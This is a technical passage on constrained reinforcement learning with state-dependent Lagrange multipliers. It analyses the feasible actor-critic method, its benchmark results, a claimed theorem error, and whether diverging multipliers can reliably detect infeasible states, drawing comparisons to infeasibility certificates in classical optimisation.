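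Another variant gives the multiplier network the target speed $z$ as an extra input, so that one agent can handle a range of target speeds. After training on targets from 0 to 0.5 m/s, the agent exceeded each of these targets by at most 0.05 m/s. At 0.6 m/s, outside the training range, it fell 0.04 m/s short of the target, and its penalty was 774 W, compared with 361 W at 0.5 m/s.

Bohez and colleagues also trained a real Sawyer arm to reach a target while keeping a cube in its gripper visible to a camera at least 95% of the time. Nearly all the weight was on visibility until the arm met this requirement, after about 200 training steps. The weight on reaching the target then rose to about 80%, averaged over states.

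### The feasible actor-critic algorithm

Ma and colleagues applied the same idea to safety limits. Their algorithm, FAC, searches for a saddle point of the pointwise Lagrangian weighted by the start distribution, maximising over the policy and minimising over nonnegative multiplier functions. Theorem 7 in their paper justifies this weighting with a rescaling argument.

FAC builds on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the agent for randomness in its choice of actions, to encourage exploration. Soft actor-critic is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from experience collected by earlier versions of the policy. FAC trains four kinds of network, each with two hidden layers of 256 units: a reward critic $Q$ (in two copies), a cost critic $Q_c$, a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and a multiplier $\lambda_\xi$ with weights $\xi$.

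The reward critic learns as in soft actor-critic. Its target for a stored transition is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, including the bonus for randomness. The cost critic minimises the squared error

$$\tfrac12\Big(Q_c(s,a)-\big[c(s,a)+\gamma_c\,\bar Q_c(s',a')\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs, $a'$ is an action drawn from the current policy in the next state $s'$, and $\bar Q_c$ is a slowly changing copy of the cost critic. The slow copy, called a target network, keeps the prediction from chasing its own latest changes.

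The policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal B,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-Q(s,a)+\lambda_\xi(s)\,\big(Q_c(s,a)-d\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the replay buffer and $\alpha$, the temperature, sets the size of the randomness bonus. The limit $d$ has no effect on this step, because it does not depend on the action. The multiplier network maximises the last term alone, and its gradient for one sample is

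$$\big(Q_c(s,a)-d\big)\,\nabla_\xi\lambda_\xi(s).$$

This update performs dual ascent through the multiplier network. If the limit is 10 and the critic predicts a cost of 12, the update raises $\lambda(s)$ in proportion to the difference of 2. If the critic predicts 6, it lowers $\lambda(s)$ in proportion to the difference of 4. Unlike entries in a table, the multipliers for different states share the weights $\xi$, so an update for one state also changes the multipliers for others.

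Each iteration of the algorithm runs in this order:

1. The agent acts, and the transitions go into the replay buffer.
2. The critics update on a batch of 256 stored transitions.
3. The policy and the temperature update on every second iteration in the speed-limit tasks, and on every fourth in the obstacle tasks.
4. The multiplier network updates on every sixth or twelfth iteration, respectively.
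5. The target networks move 0.5% of the way towards the current ones.

The delayed updates are meant to stabilize training. For the same reason, Ma and colleagues start training the multiplier only when predicted costs approach the limit.

Every multiplier update relies on the cost critic, and good data on violations may become scarce as the policy improves. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with FAC, describes this problem for feasibility estimates: a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from, so the estimates get worse and the policy becomes less safe.

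### Which method came first

The 2019 method was model-free, meaning that it learned without a model of the environment's dynamics. It imposed a constraint in every visited state and represented the multipliers with a network that generalises across states. It trained from a replay buffer, as FAC does. Ma and colleagues do not cite it in the FAC paper, and they call FAC "the first model-free constrained RL method that considers statewise safety".

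The claim holds only if a floor on walking speed does not count as a safety constraint, though mathematically the two differ only by a sign. FAC added the distinction between feasible and infeasible states, and proposed reading a very large multiplier as a sign that no policy can make a state safe. Bohez and colleagues had already noticed that some states cannot meet a fixed floor, such as those in which a pendulum is still swinging up, but they suggested letting the floor vary with the state.

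Later papers did not always credit the earlier method. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, credits the DeepMind paper with the scalar Lagrangian method and FAC with the multiplier network.

### FAC's results in 2021

Ma and colleagues compared FAC with three established methods. Two, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, add a scalar multiplier to standard policy-improvement algorithms. The third, constrained policy optimization (CPO), is designed to keep each policy update within the averaged constraint.

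In the first set of tasks, three simulated robots walked under a speed limit of 1.5. On all three, FAC had the highest average return and kept the average speed below the limit. On the four-legged Ant, FAC averaged a return of 2,121 at a speed of 1.48, while TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 2,017 at 1.52. Some leads were small. On HalfCheetah, FAC averaged 1,318 and CPO 1,303, with a standard deviation of 120 for CPO across five training runs.

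The second set came from Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot collects rewards in an arena with obstacles. Unsafe actions had a cost of 1 and others 0, and at most 10% of the actions in an episode were allowed to be unsafe. Ma and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and set $d$ to $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$, the cost value at this rate when unsafe actions are spread evenly over time. They counted a test episode as dangerous if more than 10% of its actions were unsafe.

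| Task and method | Return | Unsafe actions (%) | Dangerous episodes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button: FAC | 17.1 | 6.4 | 3 |
| Point-Button: CPO | 25.7 | 13.2 | 73 |
| Point-Button: TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5 | 52 |
| Point-Button: PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1 | 66 |
| Car-Goal: FAC | 7.5 | 6.1 | 8 |
| Car-Goal: CPO | 18.6 | 16.7 | 77 |
| Car-Goal: TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3 | 69 |
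| Car-Goal: PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8 | 47 |

The number of dangerous episodes and the return both fell sharply. On Car-Goal, the return was about a third lower than even that of the lowest-scoring baseline. Ma and colleagues also plotted predicted cost values for batches of states. The distribution under TRPO-Lagrangian peaked near the limit, with about half the states above it, while most states under FAC were below it.

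Part of this difference would arise without any state-dependent multiplier. A method with an average rate of 10% will exceed 10% in about half of its episodes if the spread is symmetrical, and FAC's average was only 6.4%. If episode rates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points, lowering the mean from 10% to 6.4% would by itself reduce the share of episodes above 10% from 50% to under 4%. A scalar method with a stricter limit, tuned to the same average cost as FAC, would have been a more informative baseline, but the paper does not include one.

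The base algorithms also differed. All three baselines were on-policy, meaning that each update used only fresh experience from the current policy. FAC reused stored experience and had soft actor-critic's exploration bonus. The speed-limit results suggest that this difference mattered. Any policy that satisfies the pointwise constraint also satisfies the averaged one, so the best attainable return was at least as high for the baselines as for FAC. FAC's higher returns must therefore come from better optimisation, which could be due to its base algorithm, its tuning or easier training with $\lambda(s)$, and the experiments cannot separate these causes.

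### Comparisons on a common base algorithm

In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed the largest confounder by implementing FAC and a scalar Lagrangian method on the same off-policy algorithm, TD3, with the same network sizes, cost limit (0.1) and learning rates. They updated the multiplier network less often than the scalar multiplier, as in the original FAC. Unsafe steps had a cost of 1 and all other steps had a cost of 0.

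One experiment used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, at twice its usual traffic density. The car incurred a cost each time it collided or left the road. The average cost per episode was 9.2 with the scalar multiplier and 3.3 with FAC, but the car reached its goal in 74% of episodes with the scalar and 68% with FAC. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for the success rates but not for the costs. In a simpler task, in which a race car had to stay below 1.5 m/s, the costs were about the same (7.3 for the scalar and 7.8 for FAC), and FAC earned somewhat more reward.

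A third method in the same tests replaced the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty of 5 on any predicted excess over the limit. It had the lowest cost and highest reward in the speed task, and in MetaDrive it had a 73% success rate and a cost of 4.3. On these tasks, the advantage over a scalar multiplier therefore did not depend on learning a separate multiplier for each state.

The same group extended the comparison to six tasks in 2023. The results of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, were as follows, with the share of unsafe steps measured after training:

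| Task | Return, scalar | Return, FAC | Unsafe steps, scalar (%) | Unsafe steps, FAC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with speed limit | 897 | 979 | 27.2 | 1.1 |
| Balancing a pole | 232 | 214 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Quadrotor path tracking | 241 | 218 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Safety Gym navigation | 12.3 | 9.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Arm pushing a cube | 0.77 | 0.92 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| Driving | 0.74 | 0.69 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

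FAC had fewer unsafe steps in five of the six tasks, but the confidence intervals overlap in all but the speed-limit and driving tasks. Its return was lower in four tasks. Over the whole of training, it had fewer unsafe steps in all six tasks, although the margin was small in path tracking and Safety Gym. Both toolkit papers warn that raising the multiplier's learning rate can ruin performance, especially for FAC.

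GUARD points the other way. There Zhao, Sun and colleagues put both kinds of multiplier on the on-policy algorithm TRPO and found that the network gave higher reward but also higher cost, most visibly for the Swimmer and Ant robots. Their printed formula, however, is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\lambda(s)\,(C(\pi)-d)\big],$$

which multiplies $\lambda(s)$ by the violation of the averaged constraint. That violation is the same number for every state, so it can be taken outside the expectation, and only the mean of $\lambda$ remains. As written, this is a scalar multiplier with extra parameters, and it gives dual ascent no reason to charge more in dangerous states. The result is therefore weak evidence about pointwise constraints.

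The cost limits also restrict what these comparisons can show. At a limit of zero, the averaged and pointwise constraints permit the same policies, apart from start states of probability zero. GUARD used a limit of zero and the SafeRL-Kit tests used 0.1, which is small when one certain violation adds almost 1 to the cost value. So these benchmarks mainly compare how well two training methods approach nearly the same goal. FAC's own Safety Gym tests used a limit of 10, which let low-cost states offset high-cost ones far more, but the methods they compared did not share a base algorithm.

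### Two theorems that conflict

Ma and colleagues prove in Theorem 8 that, when all start states are feasible, any policy that satisfies the pointwise constraint also satisfies the averaged one, so the best return under the pointwise constraint cannot be higher than the best return under the averaged one.

Their Theorem 9 states the reverse inequality, under assumptions about convexity and duality. Both theorems can hold only if the two optima are equal, and in general they are not. The error is in a lemma about minimising a function over one of its arguments.

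If $f(x,y)$ is jointly convex in $x$ and $y$, then $g(x)=\inf_y f(x,y)$ is convex, not concave as Lemma 10 claims. For example, $f(x,y)=x^2+y^2$ gives $g(x)=x^2$. To prove convexity in general, let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be such that $f(x_1,y_1)$ and $f(x_2,y_2)$ are close to $g(x_1)$ and $g(x_2)$. Since $f$ is convex, its value at the midpoint of $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$ is at most the average of its values at those two points. The value of $g$ at the midpoint of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is no larger, because $g$ minimises over all $y$.

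To see how the lemma enters the proof, let $h(s)$ be the smallest loss (negative return) attainable from start state $s$ within the limit, computed through the dual problem. Ma and colleagues argue in three steps:

1. The optimal loss of the averaged problem is at least $h(\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the mean start state.
2. $h(\bar s)$ is at least the average of $h(s)$ over start states.
3. The average of $h(s)$ is at least the optimal loss of the pointwise problem.

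Step 2 holds when $h$ is concave, which the paper derives from Lemma 10. Under the corrected lemma, $h$ is convex, so the inequality in step 2 reverses and the argument no longer holds.

A small example meets the convexity assumption and shows the failure in numbers. Start states $s=0$ and $s=0.5$ are equally likely, and the agent picks one action $a$ with loss $(a-1)^2/2$ and cost $a+s$. The limit is 0.75. From $s$, the best permitted action is $0.75-s$, so

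$$h(s)=\tfrac12\,(0.25+s)^2.$$

The optimal pointwise loss is 0.156, the average of $h(0)=0.031$ and $h(0.5)=0.281$. Under the averaged constraint, the agent can choose $a=0.5$ from both states, for a loss of 0.125. This loss equals $h(0.25)$, the value of $h$ at the mean start state. Step 2 therefore fails, because it would require 0.125 to be at least 0.156.

Duality gives the correct inequality between the pointwise and averaged losses without assuming convexity in the state. The dual of the pointwise problem maximises over all nonnegative functions $\lambda(s)$, including the constants, which are the scalar multipliers of the averaged problem. Maximising over a larger set cannot lower the result, so the pointwise loss is at least as high as the averaged one whenever neither problem has a duality gap.

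The third version of the FAC paper (June 2021) contains both Lemma 10 and Theorem 9, and its conclusion repeats the claim about reward. The algorithm does not depend on either result. In the paper's Safety Gym experiments, FAC earned less reward than every baseline, which agrees with the corrected inequality. Ma and colleagues describe this sacrifice as reasonable.

### Which multiplier belongs in the policy gradient

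A second theoretical problem does affect the algorithm. The Lagrangian multiplies the cost of a whole trajectory starting at $s_0$ by $\lambda(s_0)$, but FAC's policy update uses $\lambda(s)$ for whatever state $s$ it draws from the replay buffer. These multipliers generally differ.

The exact gradient follows from the policy gradient theorem, a standard result on how a value function responds to the policy's parameters. With $N^\pi(s_0,s)$ again standing for the expected discounted visits to $s$ from a start at $s_0$, the theorem gives

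$$\nabla_\theta V_c^\pi(s_0)=\sum_s N^\pi(s_0,s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q_c^\pi(s,a).$$

A change in the policy at $s$ matters in proportion to how often trajectories from $s_0$ get there. To differentiate the Lagrangian, multiply by $\rho(s_0)\lambda(s_0)$, sum over start states, and treat the reward in the same way without the multiplier. Collecting the terms for each visited state gives

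$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_s m^\pi(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\Big[Q^\pi(s,a)-\bar\lambda(s)\,Q_c^\pi(s,a)\Big],$$

$$\bar\lambda(s)=\frac{\sum_{s_0}\rho(s_0)\,N^\pi(s_0,s)\,\lambda(s_0)}{\sum_{s_0}\rho(s_0)\,N^\pi(s_0,s)}.$$

The denominator is the density $m^\pi(s)$ from the previous section. The correct multiplier at $s$, $\bar\lambda(s)$, is thus an average of the multipliers of the start states that lead to $s$, weighted by the share of visits to $s$ that come from each. Apart from the randomness bonus, FAC uses the same expression with $\lambda(s)$ in place of $\bar\lambda(s)$ and the buffer's distribution in place of $m^\pi$. The 2019 method makes the same substitution when it improves the policy.

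Weighting the cost incorrectly can leave a violation in place permanently, as the following example shows. An agent always starts on a ramp, where it has no choice and incurs a cost of 0.4. It then reaches a junction and picks a speed $a$, with reward $-(a-1)^2/2$ and cost $a$. There is no discounting, and the limit on the cost value is 0.75. The cost value is $0.4+a$ from the ramp and $a$ from the junction, so a safe agent must choose $a\le0.35$.

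If the multiplier applied at the junction is $p$, the best speed there is $1-p$. The exact gradient applies the ramp's multiplier, because every visit to the junction comes from the ramp. Dual ascent raises that multiplier to 0.65, which lowers the speed to the required 0.35. FAC instead applies the junction's own multiplier, which responds only to the cost from the junction onwards. This multiplier stops rising at 0.25, when the speed is 0.75 and the cost from the junction equals the limit. The cost from the ramp is then 1.15, more than 50% over the limit. The ramp's multiplier keeps growing, but this has no effect because the agent has no decision to make on the ramp. Anyone who treats a very large multiplier as a sign of infeasibility would wrongly conclude that the ramp cannot be made safe.

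If networks replace the table, the growing multiplier on the ramp might also raise the multiplier at the junction, because the two share weights. That could reduce the violation, but only if the network happens to generalise that way.

One might defend FAC by treating every state in the buffer as a possible start state. The objective would then be

$$\sum_s\mathcal B(s)\,\big[V^\pi(s)-\lambda(s)\,(V_c^\pi(s)-d)\big],$$

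where $\mathcal B(s)$ is the share of stored experience in $s$. This does not remove the mismatch, because an action at the junction still affects the cost from the ramp. If the buffer contains both states equally often, the correct price at the junction is the average of the two multipliers. The solution has a multiplier of 1.3 on the ramp and 0 at the junction, which again gives a price of 0.65.

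A close parallel in unconstrained reinforcement learning is *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani et al., 2021), which studies objectives that sum state values, each weighted by a fixed "interest" in that state. The paper shows that the exact policy gradient must give each state an emphatic weighting, which accounts for the interest in the earlier states that lead to it. In a constrained problem, the reward has interest 1 in every state, whereas the cost has interest $\lambda(s)$. The two terms therefore need different emphatic weightings, and the ratio between them is $\bar\lambda(s)$.

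Common off-policy methods leave out these weightings and follow what Graves and colleagues call a semi-gradient. *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (Imani et al., 2018) showed experimentally that such methods can miss the optimum. Graves and colleagues later proved this for a problem with three states, two of which give the policy the same input. They also explained why leaving out the weightings often works in practice. If the policy is flexible enough, the semi-gradient leads to the same solution as the exact gradient.

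That reassurance does not apply when multipliers vary by state. With an ordinary reward, one policy can be best from every state, so a sufficiently flexible policy need not trade one state off against another. When the ramp and the junction have different multipliers, the best speed at the junction depends on whether the policy is optimized from the ramp or from the junction. The shortcut gave the wrong answer in the example even though the policy was free to choose any speed.

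The two multiplier values agree if $\lambda$ is constant (the scalar case) and in one-step problems such as the two-state example, which visit only the start state. They also agree if the state records where the episode began and the multiplier depends only on that record. More generally, the error is small if the multiplier changes little along each trajectory. This may apply to the Minitaur, which repeats nearly the same motion throughout an episode.

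When the limit is zero, the shortcut can lead to a safe policy even with the wrong multiplier. Suppose that costs are never negative, there are finitely many states, the cost estimates are exact, and the buffer continues to cover every state. Wherever the cost value is positive, the multiplier keeps rising until the policy picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Where the cost value is zero, no action could do better. If training converges, the policy's action in every state therefore minimises expected cost given what follows, which is the condition for a policy that minimises cost from every state. Such a policy satisfies the limit wherever any policy can. The ramp example needs a positive limit because only then can the junction have a cost that is permitted there but too large for the ramp. FAC's Safety Gym tests used a positive limit, $d=10$.

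## Infeasible states and diverging multipliers

A car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$ metres per second, or 40 m from 20 m/s. If an obstacle is 35 m ahead at that speed, the car will hit it under any policy, and full braking only lowers the impact speed to about 7 m/s. No policy can remove the violation in such a state, so dual ascent keeps raising the multiplier there. Ma and colleagues proposed using this growth to detect infeasible states.

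### Which states are feasible

A state is feasible under a policy $\pi$ if $V_c^\pi(s)\le d$, and the feasible region of $\pi$ is the set of all such states. A state is infeasible if $V_c^\pi(s)>d$ for every policy. All other states make up the largest feasible set, which contains the feasible region of every policy.

For the car, with a limit of zero on collisions, the largest feasible set contains the states whose distance to the obstacle is at least $v^2/10$. (The FAC paper's appendix gives this inequality correctly, but a figure caption reverses it.) A policy that never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² has a smaller feasible region, because it needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s. A car 15 m from the obstacle at that speed is in a feasible state, but it will crash under this policy.

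With finitely many states and actions, a single policy can satisfy the constraint at every state in the largest feasible set. Minimising expected cost while ignoring reward is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so one policy attains the lowest possible cost value, $V_c^*(s)$, from every state. The largest feasible set is therefore the set of states with $V_c^*(s)\le d$.

Papers define "feasible" differently, as Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Ma and colleagues limit the discounted total of future costs, whereas Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the constraint to hold at every future step. The two definitions can disagree when the limit is positive. The car 35 m from the obstacle crashes after 2.6 seconds of full braking. Suppose its policy acts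 100 times a second, the discount factor is 0.99 and a crash incurs a single cost of 1. The lowest possible discounted total is then $0.99^{259}\approx0.07$. With a limit of 0.1, the state is feasible under Ma and colleagues' definition, even though the crash is certain.

A short planning horizon causes a similar problem. Yang and colleagues call a state initially feasible if, starting there, some policy meets the constraints that the algorithm imposes, which may cover only a few steps. An initially feasible state is endlessly feasible if every such policy leads only to initially feasible states. In their braking simulation, a controller that planned five steps ahead, with no condition on where the plan ended, drove the car into states from which it could not prevent a violation.

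They also observe that the feasible region of a learned policy typically starts small and grows during training. Early on, the policy fails in many states that a better policy could handle. A detector of infeasible states has to distinguish these states from those where every policy fails.

### Why the multiplier should diverge

The proof that Ma and colleagues give is two sentences long: in an infeasible state the cost value always exceeds the limit, so the gradient of the multiplier is always positive and drives it to infinity. The argument is easier to check with a separate multiplier for each state. After $K$ updates with step sizes $\eta_k$, the multiplier of an infeasible state is

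$$\lambda_K(s)=\lambda_0(s)+\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\eta_k\big(V_c^{\pi_k}(s)-d\big)\ \ge\ \lambda_0(s)+\delta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\eta_k,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy at update $k$ and $\delta$ is a lower bound on the violation. The right-hand side grows without limit if $\delta$ is positive, the step sizes add up to infinity and nothing else changes $\lambda(s)$.

Every policy violates the limit at an infeasible state, but infeasibility alone does not prevent the violation from shrinking towards zero over a sequence of policies. If the violation were $1/k^2$ at the $k$th update, a multiplier with a step size of 1 would rise by less than 1.65 in total. With finitely many states and actions, the violation cannot shrink towards zero, because some policy attains the lowest cost value $V_c^*(s)$ and every policy therefore violates the limit by at least $\delta=V_c^*(s)-d>0$. However, the algorithm uses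 a critic's estimate of the cost value, so the multiplier falls if the critic underestimates the cost by more than the true violation.

Constant step sizes and step sizes of $1/k$ both sum to infinity. If each step size is half the previous one, the sum is only twice the first step size, and the multiplier levels off. In practice every training run ends, so an "infinite" multiplier is one that has become large by then. Its size depends on the violation, the learning rate, and how often the state comes up.

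The remaining assumption does not hold for a multiplier network. The gradient in FAC has one entry per network weight, each entry can be positive or negative, and updates for other states can undo the increase in an infeasible state's multiplier. In the extreme case, the network cannot distinguish an infeasible state with a violation of 0.1 from a feasible state with slack of 0.3. If both occur equally often, the average update is negative and their shared multiplier falls to zero, even though the infeasible state violates the limit under every policy.

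### Reading the multiplier as an indicator

Ma and colleagues combine the divergence argument with complementary slackness to infer from a state's multiplier whether the state is feasible. The first three rows below give their classification, and the last row adds a case they omit.

| Multiplier | Constraint under the optimal policy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Slack | Inside the feasible region |
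| Positive and finite | Tight | On the boundary of the feasible region |
| Infinite (in practice, above a threshold) | Violated under every policy | Infeasible |
| Zero | Tight | Feasible; the limit does not affect the best action |

The "boundary" here is that of the optimal policy's feasible region, and a state on it may be far from infeasible. In the two-state example from the first section, state 2 has a multiplier of 0.5 and a cost at the limit of 0.5, but the agent could reduce that cost to zero by choosing $a=0$.

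A tight constraint has a zero multiplier when the action that the agent would choose anyway has a cost exactly equal to the limit. If the cost in the two-state example were $0.5a$, the agent's preferred action $a=1$ would cost 0.5, and no penalty would be necessary. This is a coincidence when the limit is positive, but it is normal when the limit is zero and costs are nonnegative, because every state that meets the limit then has a cost value of exactly zero. Its constraint is therefore tight, however far away the nearest hazard is, and the first row of the table never applies. Dual ascent also can't lower a multiplier without slack, so violations early in training can leave a large multiplier in a state that the final policy handles safely.

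Ma and colleagues count a multiplier as infinite when it exceeds a threshold based on the stationarity condition, which requires the gradients of reward and weighted cost to cancel. They divide the average size of the reward gradient by that of the cost gradient, which gives a threshold of 2 in their Safety Gym tasks. This threshold scales correctly with cost, since multiplying all costs by 10 divides both the threshold and the correct multipliers by 10. But under stationarity, the ratio in each state equals that state's correct finite multiplier. A threshold based on averages is therefore close to a typical finite multiplier, and above-average multipliers in feasible states can exceed it.

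The experimental evidence consists of six frames, three from one episode of each Safety Gym task. In Point-Button, the multiplier is above 2 at first, while the agent turns round and waits for moving blocks to pass. It then drops to a finite value as the agent steers around obstacles, and reaches zero when the way ahead is clear. In Car-Goal, the multiplier is finite while the agent steers around obstacles and zero later, when the agent drives straight.

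These actions fit the classification but are not independent evidence for it, because Ma and colleagues trained the policy to weight cost by $\lambda(s)$. The policy would behave cautiously wherever the multiplier was high, whether or not the state was infeasible. To confirm that the first Point-Button frame shows an infeasible state, one would have to run the safest available policy from that state many times and average the cost.

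The braking car would have allowed an exact test of the multiplier network, because the car's largest feasible set has a formula. The FAC paper does not run that test, but it does use the car to test a method with an averaged constraint. Ma and colleagues trained that method on feasible start states, then drove the car from a grid of 10,000 start states and recorded the collisions. The region in which the car stayed safe matched the largest feasible set poorly.

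They do give a good reason for wanting more than a cost critic. Two of the six frames have a predicted cost above the limit, and the critic alone cannot show which of these violations a better policy could remove. They also admit that predicted costs in the "boundary" frames do not equal the limit as the theory requires, and leave a more accurate rule to future work. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) adopts the same three-way classification for motorway driving, again with a hand-set threshold. Zhang and colleagues report that multipliers identify local risk reliably when training is stable.

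### Testing the detector on two states

Two one-step problems show how a threshold can fail. In both, the agent picks a speed $a\ge0$ with reward $-(a-1)^2/2$, and the cost must not exceed 0.5.

In the infeasible state the cost is $0.8+0.2a$, which is at least 0.8. The best action for a given multiplier $\lambda$ is $a=1-0.2\lambda$ until $\lambda$ reaches 5, and $a=0$ from then on. Since $a=0$ already minimizes the cost, raising $\lambda$ further does not change the action. The violation stays at 0.3, so the multiplier grows forever.

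In the feasible state the cost is $0.49+0.02a$, so any speed $a$ up to 0.5 is safe. The best speed for a given multiplier $\lambda$ is $1-0.02\lambda$, which equals 0.5 at $\lambda=25$. The multiplier has to be this large because slowing down barely reduces the cost.

Dual ascent from zero with a step size of 1 gives:

| Updates | Infeasible state: $\lambda$ | Infeasible state: violation | Feasible state: $\lambda$ | Feasible state: violation |
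|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.332 | 0.1 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 31.2 | 0.300 | 1.0 | 0.0096 |
| 1,000 | 301 | 0.300 | 8.2 | 0.0067 |
| 10,000 | 3,001 | 0.300 | 24.5 | 0.0002 |

A detector that labels a state infeasible once its multiplier reaches 5 can make errors in both directions. The threshold seems natural because raising the multiplier past 5 has no further effect in the infeasible state. But the feasible state's multiplier also crosses 5 after 558 updates, and the detector misclassifies that state from then on. If a state's cost were 0.501 whatever the agent did, the state would be infeasible, but the detector would miss it until its multiplier reached 5, which would take 5,000 updates.

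No fixed threshold works for all feasible states. Suppose that some safe action $a_0$ earns $J(a_0)$ and stays below the limit by a margin $\sigma$. At the correct multiplier $\lambda^*$, no action can give the Lagrangian a value above the constrained optimum $J^*$, so $J(a_0)+\lambda^*\sigma\le J^*$ and

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J^*-J(a_0)}{\sigma}.$$

In the feasible state, $a_0=0$ has a margin of 0.01 and gives a bound of 37.5 on the multiplier. To guarantee a multiplier below 5 with the same loss of reward, the margin would have to be at least 0.075. The bound grows without limit as the margin shrinks to zero, so a threshold is least reliable for states that are only just feasible.

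Capping the multiplier is more serious because it changes the policy. Yu and colleagues cap $\lambda(s)$ at a large value $\lambda_{\max}$ to keep infeasible states from making the Lagrangian diverge, and argue that the capped problem becomes equivalent to the original as $\lambda_{\max}$ goes to infinity. A cap of 5 does no harm in the infeasible state above, but in the feasible state it leaves the agent at $a=0.9$ with a cost of 0.508, and further training cannot remove the violation.

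Unlimited growth does not prove infeasibility either. The ramp in the previous section was feasible, but its multiplier grew because FAC applied the wrong multiplier at the junction. A multiplier can also keep growing when it is applied correctly. For example, if the cost is $0.5+0.5a^2$, only $a=0$ meets the limit. The best action for multiplier $\lambda$ is $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is never exactly zero, so no finite multiplier enforces the constraint. After 1,000 updates the multiplier is about 10.5 and still rising, although the violation has fallen to 0.004 and tends to zero. The state is feasible, but no action has a cost strictly below the limit, so Slater's condition fails.

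The size of a multiplier therefore measures how much reward the agent must give up for each unit of cost it avoids, and it is a poor measure of feasibility. A growing multiplier shows that the current policy still breaks the limit. If each state has its own multiplier and the step size is known, the growth gives the same information as the violation. Only a violation that remains when the policy can no longer lower the cost shows that a state is infeasible. A direct test is to train a second policy to minimise cost alone and check whether its cost value meets the limit. Another test uses the safety value function, which is the worst constraint value along a trajectory.

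### Certificates in classical optimisation

Optimisation solvers have to answer the same question, and for linear constraints they can prove the answer. The infeasible state has two constraints, $0.2a\le-0.3$ and $-a\le0$. Adding 0.2 times the second to the first gives $0\le-0.3$, which is false, so no action satisfies both. The weights 1 and 0.2 are a certificate of infeasibility that anyone can check by arithmetic. By Farkas' lemma, every infeasible system of linear constraints has such a certificate. The feasible state has none. The same steps, with a weight of 0.02 on the second constraint, give $0\le0.01$, which is true.

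Diverging multipliers can supply these weights, because the certificate depends only on the multipliers' direction, not their size. If $\mu$ is the multiplier for the constraint $a\ge0$, stationarity at $a=0$ gives $\mu=0.2\lambda-1$. Both multipliers go to infinity, but their ratio $\mu/\lambda$ tends to 0.2. It is 0.16 at $\lambda=25$ and 0.197 at $\lambda=301$.

Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming*, proved a general result of this kind for a method that alternates between updating a solution and its multipliers, much as constrained reinforcement learning does. If a linear program has no feasible solution, the multipliers diverge along a ray whose direction is a certificate of infeasibility. One can estimate this direction from the latest change in the iterates, from the iterates divided by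 the number of steps, or from a suitably scaled average. Applegate and colleagues recommend testing all three estimates at intervals and declaring the problem infeasible only when one of them satisfies the certificate conditions within numerical tolerance.

Chiche and Gilbert (2014), in *How the augmented Lagrangian algorithm can deal with an infeasible convex quadratic optimization problem*, studied a method for convex quadratic problems that adds a quadratic penalty on constraint violation. The penalty parameters also serve as step sizes. On an infeasible problem, the multipliers are unbounded if these parameters sum to infinity. If the parameters stay away from zero, the violation converges to the smallest shift of the constraints that would make them satisfiable. The multipliers eventually grow at each step by this shift times the penalty parameter. The infeasible state above behaves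 the same way under plain dual ascent. Its multiplier grows by 0.3 per update, and raising the limit by 0.3, to 0.8, would make the state feasible.

Chiche and Gilbert also describe an earlier version of their algorithm, which kept increasing the penalty parameter on infeasible problems. Stopping it at some large value would be unsatisfactory, they explain, because no value suits every problem, users would struggle to choose one for their own, and probably nothing can be said about the solution at that point. Their revised algorithm stops when the violation is as small as possible and so detects that it has solved the closest feasible problem.

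Later work showed the same behaviour in other convex problems. Dai and Zhang (2021), in *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization with Least Constraint Violation*, proved under a regularity condition that the multipliers are unbounded while the violation converges to its minimum. Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025), in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, showed under mild assumptions that the solutions approach those of the closest feasible problem. They also note that some earlier methods keep the multipliers within a bounded set and instead raise the quadratic penalty towards infinity, which typically makes each optimisation step ill-conditioned and harder to solve.

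### What a multiplier network loses

A Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions also has certificates, because its costs are linear in the occupation measure. To prove that a state $s_0$ is infeasible, it is enough to find a bounded function $W$ with $W(s_0)>d$ and

$$W(s)\le c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s')\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Applying the inequality repeatedly along a trajectory shows that $W(s_0)\le V_c^\pi(s_0)$ for every policy, so no policy can meet the limit. In the infeasible one-step problem, $W=0.8$ works. In general, $W$ has a value for every state, so a single large number $\lambda(s_0)$ cannot replace it.

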